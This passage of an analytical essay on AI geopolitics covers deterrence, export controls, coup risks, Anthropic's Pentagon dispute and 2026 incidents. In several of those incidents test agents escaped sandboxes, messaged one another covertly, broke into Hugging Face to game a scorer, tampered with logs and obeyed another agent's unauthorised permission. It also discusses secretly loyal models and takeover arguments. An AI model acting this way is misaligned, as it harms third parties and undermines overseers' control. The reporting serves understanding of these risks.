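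MIRI reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It expects sabotage only to delay a project, because developers can restore a saved copy of a damaged model, and a delay won't deter a government that thinks it is close to dominating the world. To deter it, the threat would have to extend to other targets, which makes war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even against a state that carries on, because the threat could push it towards safer methods and force it to spend money on protection instead of research. This is easier to defend than the claim that MAIM would prevent superintelligence, though they also expect that no state would actually race on at any cost.

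According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the plan largely requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep out non-state thieves but exposed enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. North Korea doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it is a state whose hackers have stolen billions of dollars from cryptocurrency exchanges. A laboratory open to Chinese sabotage might also be open to those hackers.

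*Against racing to AGI* adds that MAIM works only if the important governments already believe in it. It also predicts that any such arrangement will be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep making dangerous projects easier.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame the danger of escalation on the race to superintelligence rather than on MAIM, and say that agreed steps and inspections would reduce that danger. In September 2025 they compared MAIM with American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison looks weaker now because a much larger war began five months later, although Iran still has no known nuclear weapon.

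Other researchers would rather reduce what a leader could gain by winning the race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) aims to discourage conflict by making the AI industry better able to survive an attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. Neither approach requires a government to prove that it would bomb a data centre.

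### The strike on Sharif University

An airstrike hit the Tehran data centre that Iranian media describe as the base of the country's national AI platform. On 6 April 2026 the Associated Press reported damage to an information technology facility at Sharif University of Technology. A professor there told the agency that all the university's web services were down, according to Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026). Satellite images obtained by Al Jazeera (2026) showed clear damage to a campus building, and the damage was still visible on 12 June.

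The reported link between the strike and the AI platform comes from Iranian sources. *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (News, 2026) attributes it to the Fars News Agency. *Sharif University damaged in US-Israeli attacks on Iran* (Shafaqna) adds that Iran unveiled the platform in early 2025, after an official claimed to have brought all domestic AI projects into it. In an open letter, the president of Sharif University of Technology (2026) said the strike had destroyed servers and decades of research data. He also told Al Jazeera that the centre had spent two years training Persian-language models and served hundreds of companies. It is unclear how much of the platform was backed up elsewhere.

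The attackers may have struck Sharif for its alleged military links rather than its AI work. The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) reports that Israel had said it would strike alleged military infrastructure inside Iranian universities. The United States, the EU and Britain had already sanctioned Sharif for allegedly working with organisations involved in Iran's military and nuclear activities. But the university's president believes the attack was meant to keep Iran from having AI.

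Bombing can destroy servers that a government has gathered in one known building, but not copies of open-weight models on other machines. Months later, Recorded Future found CyberAv3ngers' probable servers set up to switch between several AI models. Iran's vice president, Mohammad Reza Aref, said that bombs could not destroy knowledge, according to The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026). He was right about what engineers know, but they still need hardware to train a large model.

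Even if the strike had fully succeeded, it would have done little to reduce Iran's power to coerce, which came mainly from missiles, drones and the Strait of Hormuz. The strike also disrupted online teaching and may have cut off companies with no connection to the war. In *As Iran shows, dual-use research risks making campuses military targets*, Ramezani (2026) warns that universities are losing their status as places apart from war, partly because they do research with military uses.

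Iran had itself used drones on 1 March to hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, disrupting banks and other businesses, as RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes. If bombing data centres becomes normal, countries with large AI industries have much more to lose than North Korea does.

### Two precedents: uranium and encryption

Nuclear controls offer some encouragement. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Treaties, inspections and export rules helped keep the number down, as did alliances and the high cost of a bomb.

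The controls also failed to stop the spread of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch engineering company, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan. His network later sold the technology abroad. Iran bought drawings and parts from 1987. Pakistan's former president Pervez Musharraf said North Korea received nearly two dozen centrifuges. The network collapsed only after Western governments intercepted a shipment to Libya in 2003.

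Buying the technology didn't quickly give Iran a usable programme. Iran did not announce that it had enriched uranium to the level needed for reactor fuel until 2006, 19 years after its first purchase. North Korea made its first bombs from plutonium produced in its own reactor, so stopping Khan would not have kept it from getting nuclear weapons.

The history of encryption is much less encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict AI. Until the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption software as a munition. American companies could sell weaker versions abroad, often limited to 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher used idle computers to break a 40-bit key in about eight days. People outside the United States could already get strong encryption, partly because copies of PGP, a program the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, had spread abroad. The United States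 government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000.

The restrictions continued to cause harm 15 years later. Many websites and browsers still supported the encryption that the government had weakened to help it spy on foreigners. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick these sites and browsers into using it, which left ordinary users exposed.

AI chips resemble nuclear equipment because few companies can make the best ones, and a large cluster needs a building and a power supply that outsiders can find. Model weights are more like encryption software, because anyone who has the file can copy it for almost nothing. AI laboratories also face the danger illustrated by Khan's career, since an employee who leaves with designs and practical knowledge may be worth more than a stolen shipment.

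Nuclear technology and encryption are both inexact comparisons for AI. Turning reactor fuel into bomb material takes further enrichment, which inspectors can measure, but a chip used to forecast the weather can be used to help attack a bank an hour later. Encryption mainly protects the person using it, whereas an AI model that finds software flaws can also be used to attack other people. Releasing strong encryption turned out well for most internet users, but that isn't good evidence that releasing every AI model would.

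### Openness or restriction

Supporters of openness argue that defenders need good models too. Hugging Face used an open-weight model while defending itself against OpenAI's agents. A bank can run such a model on its own servers without sending private code to another company. Open weights also let outside researchers look for faults without the developer's permission. The encryption export rules show the danger of a government keeping ordinary users' tools weak.

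Openness also limits the power of the companies that own the best models. If a few of them decide who may use advanced AI, they can favour certain customers or governments and cut off everyone else. Even a user who trusts these companies today might prefer a model that nobody can switch off.

The argument for restriction is that a company can lift a mistaken restriction the next day but can't undo a mistaken release. Waiting for more evidence therefore does less harm under restriction, as long as the delay doesn't leave defenders helpless. Restriction also gives defenders time to repair their systems.

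The case for restricting access is probably stronger in biology than in software. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, so giving defenders a strong model can reduce the harm that attackers do with the same model. A vaccine takes much longer to develop, test and give to people. The case is therefore strongest for a model that would substantially help someone create a dangerous virus. It is weaker for a general coding model, especially when a similar model is already free to download. Restricting the coding model would then inconvenience honest users more than North Korea's hackers, who could download the other one.

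## The case that the danger lies in who controls AI

Chip export rules, account bans and lists of trusted users all assume that the same AI system is safer with some holders than with others. The argument behind them has three steps:

1. An AI system is a tool, with no aims of its own.
2. The results of using it therefore depend on the user.
3. Governments should therefore regulate the people and organisations that hold AI, and leave the technology alone.

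### Whether a tool can be neutral

The first step rests on what philosophers call the value-neutrality thesis, which holds that a technology's uses can be good or bad but the technology itself is neither. Joseph Pitt defends it in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014). He accepts that people build things for a purpose, but argues that the things don't contain their makers' values, since nobody can examine an object and identify a value in it. Pitt takes values to be whatever motivates people to act, and a gun has no motives. He grants that engineers bring values to every design decision, because all decisions involve values, but on his view those values remain the engineers' own.

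Most philosophers of technology now disagree with Pitt. Langdon Winner gave a famous counterexample, claiming that the New York planner Robert Moses built bridges over Long Island's parkways too low for buses, which kept poor and Black people away from the beaches. Pitt notes that other scholars dispute the history. Even if Winner was right, Pitt could answer that the prejudice belonged to Moses and the bridge was only concrete. But a low bridge continues to block buses after its builder has died, whatever his successors want. Similarly, an AI model's training can determine which requests it refuses, and anyone who downloads the model gets those refusals until someone retrains it.

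*On Guns and other Devices* describes the rival view, that technologies affect people's values and way of life, so a society where guns circulate freely differs from one that controls them strictly. Pitt could agree, because a gun can make a drunken argument more likely to end in a death without having values itself.

The example of nerve gas weakens the third step of the argument. Nerve gas has no aims either, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids every member state from keeping it, however responsible its government. Regulating only the holders makes sense when officials can recognise dangerous holders in advance and keep the tool away from them.

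### Acemoglu and Amodei on control

The economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The AI Safety Debate Is All Wrong* (2024), blames much of the anxiety about AI on a habit of treating it like a person. He argues that people can use any technology for good or bad, so what ultimately matters is who controls it, what they want and what regulations they face. This test is broader than the "wrong hands" framing, because a company in Boston with bad objectives and weak regulation would fail it, just as a ministry in Tehran might. He also thinks that engineers should design AI to be as safe as possible, as they do with cars or medicines.

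Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a more dramatic version in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He asks readers to imagine that a "country of geniuses" appears somewhere in about 2027. It has 50 million inhabitants, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, and they think ten times as fast as everyone else. Amodei would worry about five things:

- The geniuses might have hostile aims of their own.
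- Terrorists might use them to cause destruction.
- A dictator or a company might use them to seize power.
- They might wreck the economy merely by competing in it.
- All the new technology might upset the world in ways nobody foresaw.

Who controls the AI is the whole problem only in the second and third cases, where Amodei assumes the geniuses do as they are told. If one country's armed forces owned them and no other country had anything comparable, he thinks a war would be like one between humans and mice.

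Amodei then ranks the actors most likely to seize power, judging them by their access to AI, existing political power and history of repression. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* gives Amodei's order as the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, other autocracies, and AI companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei describing China as "second only to the United States in AI capabilities" and admitting that it is "somewhat awkward" for someone in his job to warn about AI companies.

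Neither North Korea nor Iran has its own place on this list. Both have a history of repression, but little access to the best AI. Amodei does say that selling advanced chips to China is like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who mostly agrees with Amodei on chip exports, objects to the ranking. He would presumably name the United States as the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. He also finds it curious that AI companies are ranked last.

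### Control matters, but whose?

Amodei's list shows that someone can believe the danger of AI depends on who controls it without giving much weight to the claim that the dangerous controllers are states such as North Korea and Iran. People often treat these two claims as one.

The danger posed by whoever controls advanced AI depends on their intent, their capacity and whatever restrains them. In a hypothetical example, an isolated state has a 50% chance of wanting to coerce the world and a 1% chance of being able to, so its overall chance of doing so is 0.5%. A leading power with only a 2% chance of wanting to, but a 50% chance of being able to, has an overall chance of 1%. If courts, legislators or officials would stop half of its attempts, that chance falls to 0.5%, the same as the isolated state's. The danger from a powerful country therefore depends heavily on whether its restraints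 would hold.

| Holder | Intent | Capacity | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Threatens its neighbours and steals on a huge scale | Nuclear weapons and skilled hackers, but no leading AI | Fear of retaliation |
| Iran | Threatens shipping and has attacked its neighbours | Missiles, drones and the Strait of Hormuz, but no leading AI | Fear of retaliation |
| United States | Uses sanctions, a blockade and air strikes to change other governments' policies | The leading AI companies and the most expensive armed forces | Courts, elections, Congress and the press |
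| China | Claims Taiwan and pursues its critics abroad | AI companies close behind America's, and a huge industrial base | Dependence on trade, with few checks at home |
| AI companies | Seek profit, with no known plan to coerce governments | The models themselves, but no armed forces | Laws, competitors, customers and staff |

North Korea and Iran are hostile to the United States and its allies, but they differ from the great powers much more in their capacity to coerce than in their willingness to do so. The American blockade of Iran, for example, is also coercion.

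Restraint is harder to compare because its sources differ between states. Other countries restrain North Korea and Iran through their ability to retaliate. That ability restrains the strongest state less, and would restrain it even less if AI gave it an overwhelming lead. The rest of the world would then have to rely on that state's internal checks.

The ranking could change for smaller demands. A state needs far less capacity to extort a film studio or frighten a small neighbour than to dominate the world, so intent matters more, and North Korea and Iran would rank higher.

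### Coups from inside

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about the checks inside powerful states. It argues that the people most likely to use advanced AI to seize control of a country are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, even in established democracies.

Davidson and his colleagues point out that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to carry out orders. If AI systems took over those jobs, they argue, a leader might no longer need anyone's consent.

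AI could be openly loyal to one leader. In one scenario, an army under pressure from a rival replaces its soldiers with robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company who had replaced most of the staff with obedient AI could tell it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models could do the same to their successors, and an army could eventually buy some of them to run its equipment without knowing who controlled them. Researchers have already made experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goal until they can act on it.

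A few people could keep the most capable AI systems for themselves and use them to design weapons, hack into military robots or plan a takeover. They might not need to beat the whole army. Some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

*AI-Enabled Coups* acknowledges that its theory concerns systems far more capable than today's. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at planning, weapons design and hacking, along with robots that can replace soldiers. Nobody is known to have attempted such a coup. The argument does not depend on a foreign enemy or a disobedient AI. Perfectly obedient AI would make some of these coups easier, which is good support for the claim that control matters but gives little reason to focus only on the governments of North Korea and Iran.

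A coup like this could also lead to coercion abroad. Davidson and his colleagues point out that whoever seized the country with the best AI might come to dominate the rest of the world.

Forethought's remedies conflict with the usual advice for keeping AI out of the wrong hands. The best models are easier to guard if only a few trusted organisations have them, but Forethought thinks that a single dominant AI project would make a coup considerably more likely. It wants developers to share their systems with several independent parties, and armies to buy AI from more than one supplier, so that nobody can command enough military AI to stage a coup alone. A government could follow this advice and still deny North Korea access, though each additional organisation with access is another that a North Korean spy could join.

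### Mali, the Emirates and China

A single consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering for a system that can watch almost all of Mali, a country few people would list among the dangerous AI powers. Anthropic says the customer was Mali's state intelligence service. The system, Lakana 360, monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It can recognise a person's voice when they change SIM cards, flag people who use encryption and infer when a secret meeting has taken place.

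The consultant had the warrant check removed from the part of the platform that writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number, although Malian law requires a court order for some of the records involved. The system can keep the data indefinitely. Claude wrote software for the platform but didn't analyse the dossiers. Anthropic's ban ended Claude's help with the design, but the government had the system running on its own computers with a different model.

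Other cases in the same report involve governments with very different relations to Washington. Anthropic links one operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, an American security partner. The operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, published human rights reports under the copied identity of a real Swiss organisation, and drafted testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. Under the instructions for the testimony, neither speech was to mention the Emirates. Anthropic couldn't confirm that anyone delivered the speeches.

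In China, a police academy student used Claude to pick out ten private citizens for "control", which can mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. A Chinese operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria, and looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang. Anthropic notes that only Chinese domestic security could use those relatives as leverage. These uses are closer to coercion than most recorded misuse of AI, though they target individuals rather than governments.

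These hand-picked cases can't show which governments misuse AI most. Anthropic also had a reason to stress surveillance, because when it published the cases in September 2026, it was fighting the Pentagon in court, partly over that subject. But even a few cases show that a list containing only North Korea and Iran is incomplete.

They also fit the argument's second step, that results depend on the user. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI makes surveillance cheaper and more efficient but doesn't fundamentally change whom governments target (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026). None of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models.

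Many AI researchers share this concern. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Of those who answered the question, 73% thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. The same percentage said this about dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses. The survey is now three years old, and the question was about rulers controlling their own people, not coercing other countries.

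### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Keeping AI in American hands leaves open which Americans would control it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon's Project Maven. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two sides could not agree on how the Pentagon might use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026 Donald Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering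 national security and labelled it a supply chain risk.

The Pentagon had relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reports that Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation". Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising it.

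On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised national security work. The law was concerned with Anthropic's conduct, whatever its motives. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

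The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. It doesn't ban Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The Pentagon has a reasonable case. A commander can't depend on software that its supplier might change during a war, and voters can remove a president but not the head of a private company. These rulings also don't show that the Pentagon was planning mass surveillance.

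Anthropic argues that "lawful" may permit too much. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei points out that the US Constitution probably wouldn't stop the government from recording every conversation in public. Until recently nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out who is loyal to whom. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He considers autonomous weapons a harder case, and worries mainly that too few people would have their "fingers on the button", as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports.

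The dispute supports both sides of the argument about restraint. The American government punished a company that tried to limit what its armed forces could do with AI, and one court let a punishment stand. But the company could criticise the government openly, sue it and win one of its two cases. A North Korean programmer who set conditions for Kim Jong Un's army could not expect to do any of these things.

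### Who counts as a rogue state

No treaty defines a "rogue state", a phrase that comes mainly from American officials. In 1994 Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, named Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya as "backlash" states that defied the international community. The State Department replaced "rogue states" with "states of concern" in 2000, but the Bush administration soon brought back the older phrase.

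Lake's list was hard to explain by any consistent standard. It included Cuba, which had no nuclear weapons programme, but left out Pakistan, which had one, even though Khan's network had already sold centrifuge technology to Iran.

Critics make a similar complaint about nuclear controls. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states, those that had tested a weapon before 1967, and every other state that joins must forgo nuclear weapons. India, which never joined, called this "nuclear apartheid". The treaty commits the five to negotiate towards disarmament, but more than half a century after it took effect, they all still have nuclear weapons. India built its own, and in 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to trade with it anyway. Iran, a treaty member with no known nuclear weapons, has had its nuclear sites attacked.

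An AI regime that favoured a few countries would invite the same resentment, perhaps with more reason. The Non-Proliferation Treaty at least offers its members help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up the bomb, while a hospital in Tehran that can't use Claude gets nothing.

Defenders of the distinction can reply that a badly chosen label may still reflect real differences. North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, broke its commitments, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It has evaded sanctions by robbing cryptocurrency exchanges. The board of the UN's nuclear agency found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations in 2005 and again in June 2025. Citizens of either country who expose official wrongdoing risk prison or worse, so outsiders are less likely to hear of a secret AI project there than in a country with a free press.

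These are good reasons to trust Pyongyang and Tehran less, but the United States also left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. A standard based on conduct, such as breaking inspection agreements, stealing from other countries or attacking them, would be easier to defend than a fixed list. It would probably still apply to North Korea and Iran, along with some states that now help write the lists.

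*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* proposes judging states by whether they threaten others, not by whether they are autocratic. It points out that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from their government's AI. That would make the government repressive, but not necessarily a danger to Americans.

This is a useful correction, but past aggression is an imperfect guide. A government may have left its neighbours alone only because it was too weak to attack them, and powerful AI might change that. Amodei also objects to repression in itself. He thinks a world of rival autocracies, each too strong for its own people to overthrow, would be terrible even if none attacked another.

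### "We must get there first"

If the danger comes from bad actors controlling AI, it seems to follow that good actors should build the most powerful AI first. Anthropic argues in an essay about the United States and China in 2028 that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment", and warns that authoritarian leadership would bring automated repression. The Decoder notes that critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which doesn't sell AI, makes a similar case. It wants a coalition of democracies to pool their electricity, capital and supply chains so that AI develops "on democratic terms".

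The plan can itself involve coercion. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* describes an earlier proposal in which a coalition of democracies would use AI to gain "robust military superiority (the stick)" and offer AI's benefits to countries that stopped competing with it. Using military superiority to make countries stop competing would be compellence, regardless of who did it.

Leaders in Beijing can read these proposals, and Amodei's recommendation to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside" gives them an obvious reason to speed up their own AI work. It would also give them less reason to believe any American promise of restraint, the assurance problem that Cebul and colleagues describe. Mowshowitz supports export controls but doubts that this adversarial framing will end well.

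Amodei replied in January that there was no realistic alternative. He argued that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that nobody could enforce an agreement to stop. He may be too pessimistic about the largest training runs, which are hard to hide. He is more hopeful about an agreement on biological weapons, because he thinks dictators don't want massive bioterrorist attacks either.

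A better argument for racing is that a lead gives the developer time for safety work. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the leading models. Suppose the leading American developer has that same lead over China. It could stop for six months to test its systems and still be two months ahead. With a four-month lead, the same pause would leave it two months behind.

A lead over China improves safety only if the leading company uses it to slow down. A company eight months ahead of China may be only one month ahead of its nearest American competitor, so if it slowed down, it would lose its place at home long before China caught up. The American lead would then add little safety unless the companies agreed to slow down together or the law required it. Racing can also lead China to spend more and halve the gap, which would leave less time for safety.

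North Korea and Iran are a particularly weak reason to race. Neither is close to training a leading model, so staying ahead of them doesn't require extra speed. But both can download open-weight models. If racing makes the leading models improve faster and open models stay the same number of months behind, both countries will get more powerful AI sooner.

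## The case that the danger lies in the technology

The plan to build powerful AI before anyone else does assumes that a responsible builder could control it and that other countries could live with the result. People who think the danger lies in the technology dispute both assumptions, for different reasons. Some think that no holder could control a sufficiently powerful system. Others worry that AI will make mass killing so easy that somebody among millions of users will attempt it. Still others think AI could push governments towards war or repression even if nobody misuses it and every system works as designed. Any one of these arguments could be wrong without weakening the others.

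### Whether anyone could control it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

- Developers don't write an AI's aims. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model behaves well, but nobody can read its aims in those numbers.
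- Many different aims would produce good behaviour during training, so a model may end up with aims nobody intended. Evolution favoured people who liked sweet, energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them.
- Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without people who can switch the system off.
- A system far more capable than humans would win a conflict with them.
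- Developers can practise only on systems too weak to win. The first failure with a stronger one would be the last.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a superintelligence built by a careful laboratory in California would be as dangerous as one built by a ministry in Pyongyang, and neither builder could use it to coerce anyone for long. They therefore want a worldwide ban on building one. They suggest that nobody should hold more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight of these chips are about enough to run one model with a trillion weights.

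The argument moves too quickly from unintended aims to deadly ones. A model could have slightly wrong aims and still care about people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei objects that this kind of reasoning relies on a hidden assumption that AI would pursue a single narrow goal. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's essay replies that this is a carefully argued conclusion, and that a system with complicated aims could still behave ruthlessly. That is possible, but someone who is nearly certain of disaster has to show that it would happen.

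The comparison with evolution is also loose. Evolution could not inspect people or retrain them, whereas developers can test a model thousands of times and change its training. But a capable model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Whether developers have only one chance depends largely on how suddenly AI improves. If progress comes in small steps, the last harmless system will resemble the first dangerous one, and developers will have learned something useful from the harmless one.

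Yudkowsky and Soares have shown that control could fail, but not that it almost certainly would. But the technology would be a problem even if failure were much less likely. Suppose 20 developers each build such a system, and each has a 95% chance of keeping control. If their failures are independent, the chance that all 20 keep control is only 36%.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, although nobody had told them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access. They found ways to leave one another messages and get online, and between 10 and 13 July they used stolen credentials and software flaws to enter Hugging Face's servers.

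OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the rogue AI attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the groups identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and that 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* that OpenAI's agents also reached four other public services.

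The damage was limited. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with tests of this kind, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* reports that Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks dealing with the consequences. The agents also gained full control of a research cluster within OpenAI, but the company says they didn't affect its customers' data.

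Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could improve their test scores. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that they found a way to cheat on any task within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions. This effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check they were trying to defeat.

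Impossible tasks seem to have made the behaviour worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. One agent called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused to join in. Another wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but continued after a different agent posted permission that it had no authority to give.

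### What a more careful company could have done

OpenAI could probably have prevented the attack. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using the internet and leaving messages, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several other warnings that the company missed. Its monitoring software would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but OpenAI wasn't running it on this test. In later trials, the instructions and controls from OpenAI's public products made the model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI didn't learn that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack.

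This is evidence that the holder matters. But OpenAI is also a holder that would count as safe under the "wrong hands" framing. It is a rich American company with a large security staff, and it was running the test to find out which safeguards its models needed. It concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. A less careful organisation with the same model would presumably have done worse.

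Better security also didn't end the problem. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got out of its test environment and reached an outside chatbot, according to a lawsuit that California filed on 16 November. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the training run continue for two more hours. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had made only 27 of these incidents public. No court has tested the claims, and not all of the incidents were successful attacks. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singles out one company for risks the whole industry faces. That may be a fair defence of OpenAI, but it also suggests that the danger lies in the technology rather than in one company.

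Other companies have had similar trouble. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, the Anadolu Agency reported. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, adds that Meta's agents also left a test environment and reached an outside organisation's systems that summer. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* describes later cases, in some of which AI products accessed private accounts and messages.

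| Company | When the case became public in 2026 | What the agents did | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Attacked Hugging Face and reached four other services | About 700 agents in the main attack |
| Anthropic | July | Broke into three organisations | One model's harmful software ran on 15 systems |
| Meta | November | Read an employee's private Signal messages | Staff wrote more than 24 internal posts about unprompted actions |
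| Google | November | Took part in an attempt to hack a non-profit organisation | No damage reported |
| xAI | November | Tried to open a company's email, calendars and chat | 31 attempts in five days, none successful |

These cases aren't equally good evidence. It is unclear whether a person directed Google's agents, and Meta calls its case isolated. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that incidents at three of the companies involved the same outside supplier, so some of them may reflect a single mistake. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. In a separate AISI study that Cross mentions, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

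### What the incidents can't show about later systems

The 2026 incidents show that an AI system can cause harm its user did not intend. They are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence. The agents were pursuing a better score on a test, and Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI could reconstruct the events because the agents had written out much of their reasoning. A later system might behave better, but it might also hide its reasoning, which would make such an investigation much harder.

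In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the independent investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. This is a personal judgement that nobody can test in advance.

The incidents also give a threatened government more reason to doubt that AI agents would stop attacking once it complied, since one of OpenAI's agents acted on an order from another.

### When misuse becomes too easy

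Even an AI system that always obeyed could be too dangerous to make widely available. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

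Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably prevent crimes, the world can't reliably solve problems that need everyone's cooperation, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

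He describes four ways in which a technology could have this effect. The AI versions in the table are illustrations and not his.

| Bostrom's type | Source of the danger | Bostrom's example | A possible AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small groups can easily cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | A free model that guides amateurs to a deadly virus |
| 2a | Powerful actors have reasons to cause mass destruction | Nuclear arsenals that reward whoever strikes first | A model that finds a rival's hidden missiles |
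| 2b | Many people each do slight harm for ordinary reasons | Much worse global warming | Many developers each release a slightly more dangerous model |
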